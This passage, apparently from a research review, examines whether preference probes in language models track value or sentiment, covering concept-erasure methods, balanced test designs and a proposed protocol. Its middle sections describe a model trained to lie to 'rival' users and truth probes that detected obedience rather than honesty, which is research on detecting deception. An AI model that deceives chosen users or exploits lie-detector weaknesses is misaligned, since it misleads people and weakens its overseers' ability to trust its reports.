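In the extreme case, value and sentiment share a single direction. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* reports something close to this in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers gave the model 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. At layer 28 of 48, the direction along which the activations varied most accounted for 26.3 percent of the variance and correlated with the model's decision at 0.892. None of the other main directions correlated with the decision above 0.3.

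The researchers then compared this direction with two others from unrelated tasks. When the model judged single words as positive or negative, the words' positions along the value direction correlated at 0.964 with those along the valence axis. When it judged statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b", the correlation with a separately derived truth axis was 0.995. Pushing the activations along the value direction changed the model's sentiment analysis and its choices between words of opposite valence, but had no significant effect on its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". The researchers call this direction the valence-assent axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what the model agrees with.

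If sentiment and utility correlated at 0.964 across a set of tasks, the ceiling would be 0.27, and a preference probe would look worthless after erasure. This could mean either that the preference probe had detected only sentiment or that the sentiment probe had been detecting value. Erasing the preference direction would damage the sentiment probe just as much, so erasure cannot show whether the direction represents sentiment or value.

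The 0.964 is probably too high for ordinary requests. It comes from single words, in a task where judging a word meant judging its valence. Many of the tasks also ended in a favourable or unfavourable verdict, so part of the shared axis may represent the answer the model is about to give. The choices between pairs of words are some evidence against this, because neither option is a "yes".

The results for the preference vector are consistent with it lying partly along such an axis. Gilg and colleagues applied their probe to 500 true and 500 false statements, and the average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen-3.5-122B. True statements are not obviously more pleasant than false ones, so a probe for tone alone would probably not separate them. If truth, value and sentiment overlap in these models, erasing sentiment may damage all three.

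### Why a better linear eraser cannot rescue a refit test

A natural response is to design an eraser that spares value. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces one called SPLICE. Let c be the vector of covariances between the activations and sentiment, and let d be the vector of their covariances with utility. SPLICE looks for a matrix P that satisfies two constraints:

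- *Kernel constraint:* Pc = 0. The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero, and this condition guarantees linear guardedness.
- *Range constraint:* Pd = d. The range is the set of vectors the matrix can produce, and this condition keeps the covariance between the activations and utility exactly as it was.

Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE chooses the one that moves the activations least. LEACE solves the same problem without the range constraint.

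The two constraints can contradict each other. If c and d point the same way, P would have to map the same vector to zero and also leave it unchanged. The theorem behind SPLICE therefore assumes that the two sets of covariance directions do not overlap after whitening. With one sentiment score and one utility, this assumption excludes the shared-axis case, in which the best linear predictor of sentiment is a multiple of the best linear predictor of utility. Researchers would most need to protect value in that case.

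The two-number example shows what SPLICE does when the directions differ. Here c = (1, 0.8) and d = (0.8, 1). LEACE leaves (0, x₂ − 0.8x₁), as before, whereas SPLICE turns the activation (x₁, x₂) into

(2.22, 2.78) × (x₂ − 0.8x₁).

SPLICE preserves the covariance with utility, but like LEACE, it keeps only the quantity x₂ − 0.8x₁. It preserves the covariance by scaling this quantity up, which raises the variance of the second coordinate from 1 to 2.78. After either edit, a new linear probe correlates with utility at 0.6, the maximum possible when r = 0.8. SPLICE also moves the activations further, by a mean squared distance of 4.56, compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

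A second theorem in the paper generalises this result. If two projections have the same kernel, linear models trained on their outputs without regularisation make identical predictions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum. A projection gives two activations the same output exactly when their difference lies in its kernel, so if one of these projections gives two activations the same output, the other does too. Each set of outputs is therefore an invertible linear transformation of the other, and adjusting a probe's weights can undo that transformation.

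LEACE, Mean Projection and SPLICE all have the same kernel, so an ordinary refit test cannot distinguish them. Any edit that guards sentiment has to delete c, and LEACE deletes nothing else, so the refit probe can still use every linear score that is uncorrelated with sentiment. If a preference probe performs badly after LEACE, switching to another linear eraser will not recover the lost accuracy.

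The paper identifies two exceptions, the first of which is regularisation. Preference probes often use ridge regression, whose penalty makes performance depend on the scale of the features left after erasure. In biographies where the professor label was correlated with gender, and in online comments where toxicity was correlated with language, a regularised classifier did better after SPLICE than after LEACE when the correlation was strong. On the biographies, the researchers could no longer detect a difference when the penalty was very weak. Any such gain comes from making the remaining information easier for a penalised probe to use, and the ceiling still applies.

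The second exception is a model whose later layers stay frozen, as in an ablation experiment that gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how strongly they favoured "he" over "she" as the next word. The aim was to erase gender stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. The multiplier was 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it was 19.0 originally, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE.

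SPLICE kept more of the factual information in both models, but it made the first model use that information much more than it originally did. An ablation of tone could do the same, and the model's choices might then survive only because the edit had magnified features that normally have little influence. The researchers also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, which is where the preference vector affects Gemma's choices.

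In the biographies, the damage also grows quickly as the association strengthens. When gender matched the professor label in 90 percent of cases (a correlation of 0.8), LEACE left only 7 percent of the squared length of d, and Mean Projection left 0.1 percent. In the two-number example, which has the same correlation, LEACE leaves 8 percent. A refitted probe can still reach a correlation of 0.6 in that example by enlarging its weights, but the frozen layers of a language model can't adjust this way.

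### Limits on perfect erasure

Nonlinear erasers have a limit of their own. As before, let X be an activation, C the label to erase and Z the edited code, and let H be entropy and I shared information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if Z is fully independent of C, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | C).

After perfect erasure, the code can hold at most as much information about the activation as the uncertainty that remains about the activation once the label is known. Perfect erasure therefore removes at least as much information as the activation held about the label. If the label is evenly split between positive and negative and the activation fully determines it, erasure removes at least one bit.

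One bit is very little for an activation with thousands of numbers, but utility may depend on that bit. The same reasoning limits how much information the code can hold about utility, I(Z; u) ≤ H(u | C). If utility depends only on whether a request is harmless, and pleasant wording matches harmlessness 80 percent of the time, a code without tone can hold at most 0.72 of utility's one bit. If tone determined utility, the limit would be zero.

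An eraser that keeps as much information as the general limit allows can still remove everything about value. Suppose there are four equally common requests. A poem and a flattering scam letter sound positive, while a eulogy and a threat sound negative. The model likes the poem and the eulogy. One eraser could give the poem and the eulogy one code and the scam letter and the threat another, which preserves the model's preferences perfectly. A different eraser could pair the poem with the threat and the scam letter with the eulogy, which removes all information about those preferences. Both codes are independent of tone and keep one bit, the most the theorem allows.

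The paper builds its erasers by such pairing. It assumes a finite number of possible activations, none of which occurs with more than one label, and argues that the limit can be reached when the groups have the same list of probabilities, in any order. If the lists differ, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. In simulations with matching groups, the method reached the limit. LEACE kept a lot of information but left the concept partly recoverable, while earlier nonlinear methods removed the concept but lost much of the other information.

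Simai and colleagues, who built the autoencoder described earlier, used a simulation to test which information it loses. Each artificial data point had three hidden coordinates and a label with four classes. The label depended only on the first coordinate, to a degree α that ranged from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (complete dependence). They trained a new autoencoder at each of nine values of α, then tried to recover the label and the coordinates from its code. At every value, they recovered the label at near-chance accuracy and the two unrelated coordinates almost perfectly. The first coordinate became steadily harder to recover as α rose.

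Simai and colleagues regard this as the desired behaviour, because the method removes only the information that conflicts with erasure. In preference research, however, the coordinate tied to the label could be value itself. At α = 0.5, the four classes explain about 22 percent of the variance in the first coordinate, so a perfect eraser could preserve at most 78 percent of the coordinate's variance. This fits their report that most of the coordinate survived up to α = 0.5. At α = 1, at most 14 percent could survive.

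Some of the damage from existing erasers is avoidable. *MANCE* (Avitan, 2026) restricts each erasure step to the region of activation space that natural inputs occupy, and reports a better trade-off between removing a concept and preserving other information. Such a method can bring a probe closer to the ceiling but can't raise it.

### When erasure does no harm

If the unwanted property has no correlation with the target, the ceiling is 1, and erasure need not remove any information about the target. It can even help. For example, search engines find related documents by comparing document embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. Two texts from the same source or in the same language tend to have similar embeddings even if their subjects differ. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to erase the source or the language from the embeddings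 of ten models.

Erasing a dominant but irrelevant property made the relevant one easier to find, with the largest gains on summaries of Swiss court cases in several languages. With one model, a search for a summary's German or Italian counterpart put the right document first 17.5 percent of the time before erasure and 82.6 percent afterwards. With another model, the researchers grouped American congressional bills and newspaper articles by topic, and the share of documents that matched their group's main topic rose from 38.0 to 54.9 percent.

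The court summaries are close to an ideal case because the same decisions exist in each language, so a summary's language reveals little about its content. Fan and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that content and the unwanted property are uncorrelated, and they point out that LEACE may otherwise alter the content too. Bills and newspapers probably cover different topics, but erasure still helped there, so the harm from a modest correlation need not outweigh the benefit.

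Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasure made embeddings less useful for other tasks. They applied two erasers, one fitted to bills and newspapers and the other to two sources of legal summaries, to the embeddings of two models. They then used outside benchmarks for legal search, news search and judging how similar two sentences are. Average performance did not fall on any of the three. The clearest change was a small improvement on one legal task, from 0.197 to 0.218 on a measure of search quality. Removing the main components of variation instead of using LEACE strongly degraded performance on the benchmarks.

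This is good evidence that LEACE does little general damage to embeddings, but weaker evidence about sentiment and value, because the benchmarks did not test for information that correlates with the erased property. A tone eraser could pass every such benchmark and still remove much of the information about harmlessness in the activations. To test for that loss directly, researchers can label the tasks as harmful or harmless, without reference to the model's choices, and train a probe for that label before and after erasing tone. If the harmlessness probe loses as much accuracy as the preference probe, the loss of harmlessness information could explain the preference probe's entire drop.

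## Test designs that separate value from tone

Residualization and erasure try to separate tone from value mathematically, using tasks in which the two are correlated. Researchers can instead write or select tasks in which tone and value vary separately. A tone probe and a value probe then score the same tasks differently, so researchers can tell which one they have.

### Aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a simple game to show what goes wrong when two properties always coincide. A system prompt told a language model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model was supposed to report the bit to an ally and the opposite value to a rival:

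| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe trained on these trials to predict the bit is identical to one trained to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer ranks the trials backwards if used to detect the truth.

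Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. A probe trained on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, far below chance. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret bit was still decodable. The first result alone could easily lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the input.

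When two properties are aliased in the training data, a probe may follow either one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those rival trials the probes trained on ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969, so they mostly followed the truth. Ordinary validation doesn't show which property a probe follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

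The same thing would happen to a preference probe if every task the model liked sounded pleasant and every task it disliked sounded unpleasant. The labels "liked" and "pleasant" would be identical, so no later analysis of those tasks could show which one the probe had learned. Erasing tone from the activations would also erase their only link to the utilities. Shuffling the utilities among tasks in the same band of tone would change nothing, because those tasks would all have the same utility.

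Value and tone are only partly aliased in real task pools, because some liked tasks sound neutral or sad. Only such exceptions provide evidence about whether a probe follows value or tone. In a regression on both tone and value, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 2 when r is 0.7 and about 10 when r is 0.95.

### Why balancing is stronger than subtracting

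A larger sample can make up for the extra variance, but it can't correct errors in the tone scores, which leave some of the confound in place after subtraction. If true tone and utility have zero correlation in the test tasks, a probe that reads only tone has zero correlation with utility, even if the tone scores are inaccurate. Subtraction requires an accurate tone score for every task, but researchers who write a warm and a grim version of each task only need the warm one to be warmer.

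Balancing also avoids the collateral damage of erasure, because the correlation ceiling is 1 when tone and utility are uncorrelated.

Finally, rewriting a task is an intervention, so it can distinguish the previous section's two worlds, which have identical covariances. Making the wording one standard deviation warmer would raise utility by 0.7 standard deviations in the world where pleasant wording affects utility, and would not change it in the other.

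A more demanding test reverses the correlation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests truth probes on three sets of questions in which true answers lack a property that usually accompanies truth. In one set, the model had to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer to "What is 7+6?" appeared as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared as "[11]", which follows it. In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this set, and the remaining probe failed on another set. The low scores on the bracket set suggest that those probes had learned to detect obedience to instructions.

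The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so truth and obedience conflicted in part of the training data. The new probe scored 1.000 on all three sets, whereas a probe trained on similar facts without these questions had scored 0.105 on the brackets set. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores are partly by design, because they chose the training data with these confounds in mind. But the new probe also did best on a separate test, where the model played characters such as a flat-earther.

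A reversed set for tone would contain gloomy requests that the model likes, such as a eulogy, and cheerful ones that it dislikes, such as a jolly slogan for a fraudulent supplement. A probe that reads only tone would rank these tasks backwards, which is easier to notice than a weak correlation. As Jayabahu's result shows, a backwards ranking would indicate what the probe reads, but would not mean that the activations lack information about value.

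Balanced data only protect against confounds that researchers have thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier truth probes scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' datasets, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers both appeared under a prompt for a character who denies the facts. Some other property must have affected its score.

### Crossing moral value with grammar and price

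In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used balanced stimuli to test whether models keep different kinds of "good" separate. They began with 17 sentences describing actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68. For a second set of 68, they added a background object at four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Morality had a correlation of only 0.05 with grammar in people's ratings, and the same correlation with the objects' retail prices.

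They then asked about 30 models to rate the sentences. Grammar ratings rose with morality ratings in 11 models, and price ratings rose with morality ratings in 19. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children an average grammar rating of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects.

Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues studied the preference vector, confused morality with grammar but not significantly with price. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.80 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.40 with their moral ratings, but its moral ratings hardly depended on grammar. Nobody could have detected this asymmetry in a set of sentences where moral ones also tended to be grammatical.

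To see whether moral information caused the errors, Cho and colleagues computed a moral direction v by subtracting the mean activation of bad deeds from that of good deeds. Deleting it did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so they reversed the component along it instead:

h − 2(h · v / ‖v‖²) v.

Applying this edit at the best layer raised the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. It also improved grammar ratings but did not change ratings of animal size and other properties unrelated to value. Moral information had evidently been interfering with the price and grammar ratings.

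Reversing a component keeps the moral information that Cho and colleagues describe it as removing, since applying the edit twice restores the original activation. A better explanation may be that morality affects price ratings through several directions. Reversing one would cancel some of the others' influence, whereas deleting it would leave that influence in place. The moral ratings support this explanation. After the reversal, their correlation with human norms fell from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers, but it would probably have become negative if the model had used only this direction.

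The conflation also depends on how researchers ask for the ratings. When the models reasoned step by step before rating, the link between grammar and morality disappeared in all 11 models, and the link between price and morality disappeared in 15 of the 19. A probe might therefore mix two kinds of value when a model chooses quickly but distinguish them after it has reasoned.

These sentences can't show whether a preference probe responds to tone, because immoral deeds also sound unpleasant. Cho and colleagues found in further analyses that sentiment did not explain the link between morality and price, but a test for preferences needs tone as one of the crossed factors. Varying tone is harder than adding spelling mistakes, because a grimmer description of a request can make the request itself seem more harmful. People would have to rate the tone of each version and check separately that it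 asks for the same thing.

### One task under different preferences

Another way to break the correlation between tone and utility is to keep the task's text fixed and change what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues did this with the 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks described earlier. The gap in scores, harmful minus harmless, was negative with no persona prompt and positive under an evil persona.

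The evil persona's prompt is full of cruel words, which could also affect the probe. But both tasks in a pair follow the same prompt, so anything it adds equally to both scores cancels out. A very grim prompt might also mask the difference in tone between the two tasks and shrink the gap towards zero. It would not obviously reverse the gap's sign, so a change of sign is much better evidence than a reduction. As a further check, Gilg and colleagues used Aura, a persona that believes it has subjective experience, and found that the gap shrank but kept its sign.

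They also repeated the comparison with a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They trained a linear probe on its vectors to predict the same utilities, then applied it to the same conversations. The average gaps were:

| Probe | No persona | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

The encoder's gap moved in the same direction but stayed negative. If the two probes' units are comparable, a description of the conversation could account for about two fifths of the change in Gemma, but not for the reversal.

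The encoder carries some evaluative content because its weights were learned from utilities. At the end of the user's turn, it separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the preference vector did. Its ranking of true and false statements reversed when the prompt included an instruction to lie, so it can respond to instructions, which makes its failure to reverse under the evil persona more informative. These results also mean that a preference probe can outperform the encoder without containing a different kind of information, perhaps just because Gemma's activations describe the text in more detail. An encoder probe trained on tone ratings would be a cleaner baseline for tone.

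The tone of the task's words can't explain the reversal, since those words did not change, but the valence that the model represents still could. The prompt describes a persona that enjoys suffering, so the model may represent a harmful answer as pleasant while it plays that role. A probe for valence relative to the persona would also reverse.

Steering results are evidence against the idea that the probe measures how well a task fits the persona's instructions. Adding the vector to one task's words and subtracting it from the other's moved the probability of choosing the first task from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, averaged over six personas. Steering even made the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one, against its prompt.

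### Opposed instructions

In a more precise test, Gilg and colleagues told the model to like or dislike a particular subject. With prompts such as "You adore cheese", the change in the probe's score on cheese tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose them. A cheerful prompt could produce some of this by itself, so they also wrote opposed instructions:

- "You love cheese; you find math tedious."
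- "You love math; you find cheese tedious."

The two prompts contained the same praise and the same complaint, so their overall tone was about equal. Each test task combined the subjects that the prompts praised and complained about, as in a maths problem about cheese. A probe that tracked the general tone of the conversation would give such a task the same score under either prompt. Across 48 conditions, changes in probe score correlated at 0.88 with changes in choice. When the prompt contained only one of the two attitudes, the correlation was 0.86.

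A third version changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the persona. One ending said the persona was fascinated by TED talks on AI, and another said it found them "painfully dull". The researchers compared the probe's responses to the matching task and to other tasks, 50 in all. The matching task ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen-3.5-122B. By chance, it would rank first in about one in 50. A general change of mood would have affected every task.

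These results make overall tone an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still be detecting sentiment attached to a particular subject. While the model processes "cheese" in the task, attention could carry over the positive sentiment of "love" from the prompt. If that sentiment also determines the choice, it is hard to say how it differs from a preference. Researchers could test for this carryover by stating the preference without emotional words, for instance by saying that the persona has always picked the cheese task when given the option.

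### Weaker results on Qwen

The reversal under the evil persona appeared only in Gemma, and only in activations taken after the model's answer. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank towards zero but did not reverse in the other three cases, which were the end of the user's turn in Gemma and both positions in Qwen. Those three results fit the preference account, but they would also fit if a grim prompt masks differences in tone.

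Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, yet adding its vector hardly affected choices. Across six layers, the largest change in the probability of choosing a task was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Making the vector up to 40 times stronger raised the largest change to only 0.17. Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs of tasks, and they note that Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make adding a vector less effective.

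Fine-tuning Qwen to have sadistic preferences put those preferences in its weights rather than in a prompt. The probe trained on the original model then correlated with the fine-tuned model's utilities at −0.10, while a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model reached 0.71. Changing preferences by prompt therefore tests only whether a probe tracks prompted preferences.

Applying a fixed probe, as Gilg and colleagues did in these comparisons, is safer than training a new one for each persona. Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B under 14 system prompts. On rival trials, probes retrained for each prompt had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000, which by itself would suggest that the prompts changed how the model represents the truth. With a single fixed probe, AUCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. But a fixed probe can miss information that is still present. When the model had to infer the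 bit instead of reading it in the prompt, the AUC of fixed probes fell as low as 0.282 in one Gemma model, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Reporting results from both kinds of probe shows whether the activations changed or only the probe did.

### Reversed questions

"Yes" usually sounds more positive than "no", so a direction that seems to separate good outcomes from bad ones may only separate the two words. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) addresses this by asking the question both ways, so that "yes" is the good answer in one version and "no" is the good answer in the other.

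The value axis is a direction in Qwen3-8B intended to track whether the model expects to succeed. It is computed from 300 artificial conversations in which the model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies +1 or −1. In the first paragraph after the model has worked out the rule, the axis is the average activation after the point where the text satisfies the rule minus the average before it.

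To test the axis, they let the model work on 455 competition mathematics problems and then asked, "Do you think your answer is correct?" The activation lay further along the axis when the model replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the activation lay further along for "no". Steering the activations up the axis also made "yes" more common in reply to the original question and less common in reply to the reversed one.

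A probe for the pleasantness of the reply would have scored "yes" higher both times. The word "incorrect" is itself unpleasant, but it appears before both replies, so it can't explain the difference between them. The reversal can't separate success from the good feeling that goes with it, because "no" is good news when someone asks whether an answer is wrong, and a probe for good news would reverse too. The tokens that the axis promotes most strongly include words of encouragement such as "bonus points", so the axis may well include some positive tone.

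The value axis also shows that a probe can pass this test without measuring preference. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. When the model answered with a word, the trained word scored highest of the options in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent before training. But its score did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's list, and raising the score there did not make the model choose the word more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is.

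For preferences, the equivalent is to ask which of two tasks the model would rather do and then which it would rather skip. If adding the preference vector to a task makes the model name that task for both questions, the vector probably makes the task more noticeable. If the effect reverses from one question to the other, the vector carries information about how good the task is. Neither result depends on the words "yes" and "no".

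### A combined protocol

The proposed steps below combine these designs with the tests from earlier sections. None of the studies above ran the whole sequence. The order matters because the first two steps show how far to trust the others.

1. *Balanced stimuli.* Write several hundred tasks from many topics in a warm and a grim version. Have people rate the tone and confirm that both versions ask for the same thing. Measure the model's choices among all of them, fit utilities, and apply the existing preference probe without retraining it. Then average the two versions of each task. A tone-only probe gives every task about the same average, so its averages can't predict the average utilities. With 500 tasks, chance correlations should mostly lie within 0.09 of zero. Separately, compare how much the rewording changes the probe's score and the utility.
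2. *A positive control.* Train a probe on tone ratings, using the same layer, token and penalty as the preference probe, and put it through every later test. The training texts should be matched warm and grim versions, so that content can't help. The valence axis from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* would be a poor choice, because it nearly coincides with that study's value direction. Then check that the probe's direction really controls tone. Choi and Weber did this for their emotion probes by adding the directions while a model wrote. Three raters gave the texts an average of 7.29 out of 10 for positivity when the direction was a positive emotion and 1.08 when it was a negative one.
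3. *Erasure with a refit test.* Erase tone, then train new tone and preference probes and test both on topics absent from their training. Do this on the balanced tasks as well as the original pool. If the new tone probe still works, the erasure is incomplete and the preference probe's score means little.
4. *Reliability analysis.* Estimate from independent ratings how accurately the scores measure tone in the original pool. Then correct the partial correlation between the probe's score and utility, and repeat the calculation for a range of plausible reliabilities.
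5. *Shuffling within tone bands.* Shuffle the original pool's utilities only among tasks with similar tone scores, and retrain the probe. The tone-only probe should do about as well as before.
6. *A causal test.* Add the preference vector to the activations at one task's words. Repeat this with the tone direction and with several random directions, all scaled to the same length. Berg and Kaiser offer a useful measure, the log of one option's probability minus the log of the other's, with and without the vector on identical text. Taking the difference removes the influence of labels, order and wording. Ask the reversed question too.

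The results of the first step can be read as follows:

| Average score predicts average utility | Rewording changes the score | Rewording changes the utility | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | The probe reads tone, and the model's choices ignore tone. This is a sentiment confound. |
| no | yes | yes | The probe reads only tone, which is one of the things that affect choice. |
| yes | yes | no | The probe reads tone along with something relevant to choice. |
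| yes | yes | yes | Tone affects both. Subtracting it could remove part of the preference. |
| yes | no | no | The probe reads something other than tone, such as value, topic or harmlessness. |
| yes | no | yes | The probe misses an effect of tone on choice. |

When both the score and the utility change, the sizes of the changes matter. If the score moves by one standard deviation and utility moves by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the probe is still mostly responding to wording.

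The later steps can produce several other patterns:

- *The tone-only probe passes a test.* The test is too weak, and a pass by the preference probe counts for nothing. The usual causes are wide tone bands, noisy ratings or an incomplete erasure.
- *Erasure lowers the preference probe's accuracy in the original pool but not on the balanced tasks.* The probe lost value information that happened to correlate with tone, so the drop is no evidence of a confound.
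- *Erasure lowers it on the balanced tasks too.* If rewording also changes the utilities, tone is part of what the model chooses by. If it does not, the eraser has probably damaged something besides tone, and the tasks need checking for other differences between the versions.
- *The partial correlation disappears at plausible reliabilities.* The original pool can't rule out tone, and only the balanced tasks can support the claim.
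- *Shuffling within bands lowers accuracy.* The probe uses something that varies among tasks with the same tone score. If the probe nevertheless fails on the balanced tasks, errors in the scores are the likeliest reason.
- *The probe passes every decoding test, but adding the vector has no effect.* The activations contain information about preference, and nothing shows that the model uses it at that point. Qwen came close to this pattern.
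- *The preference vector and the tone direction shift choices equally.* Valence influences the choice, and the causal test can't distinguish it from value. If only the preference vector has an effect, tone is an unlikely explanation, provided that the tone direction demonstrably changes tone at the same strength.

When the results of the balanced tasks and the statistical tests on the original pool disagree, the balanced tasks deserve more weight because they depend mainly on whether the two versions of a task require the same thing, which people can check by reading them. Steps 4 and 5 depend on the accuracy of the tone scores.
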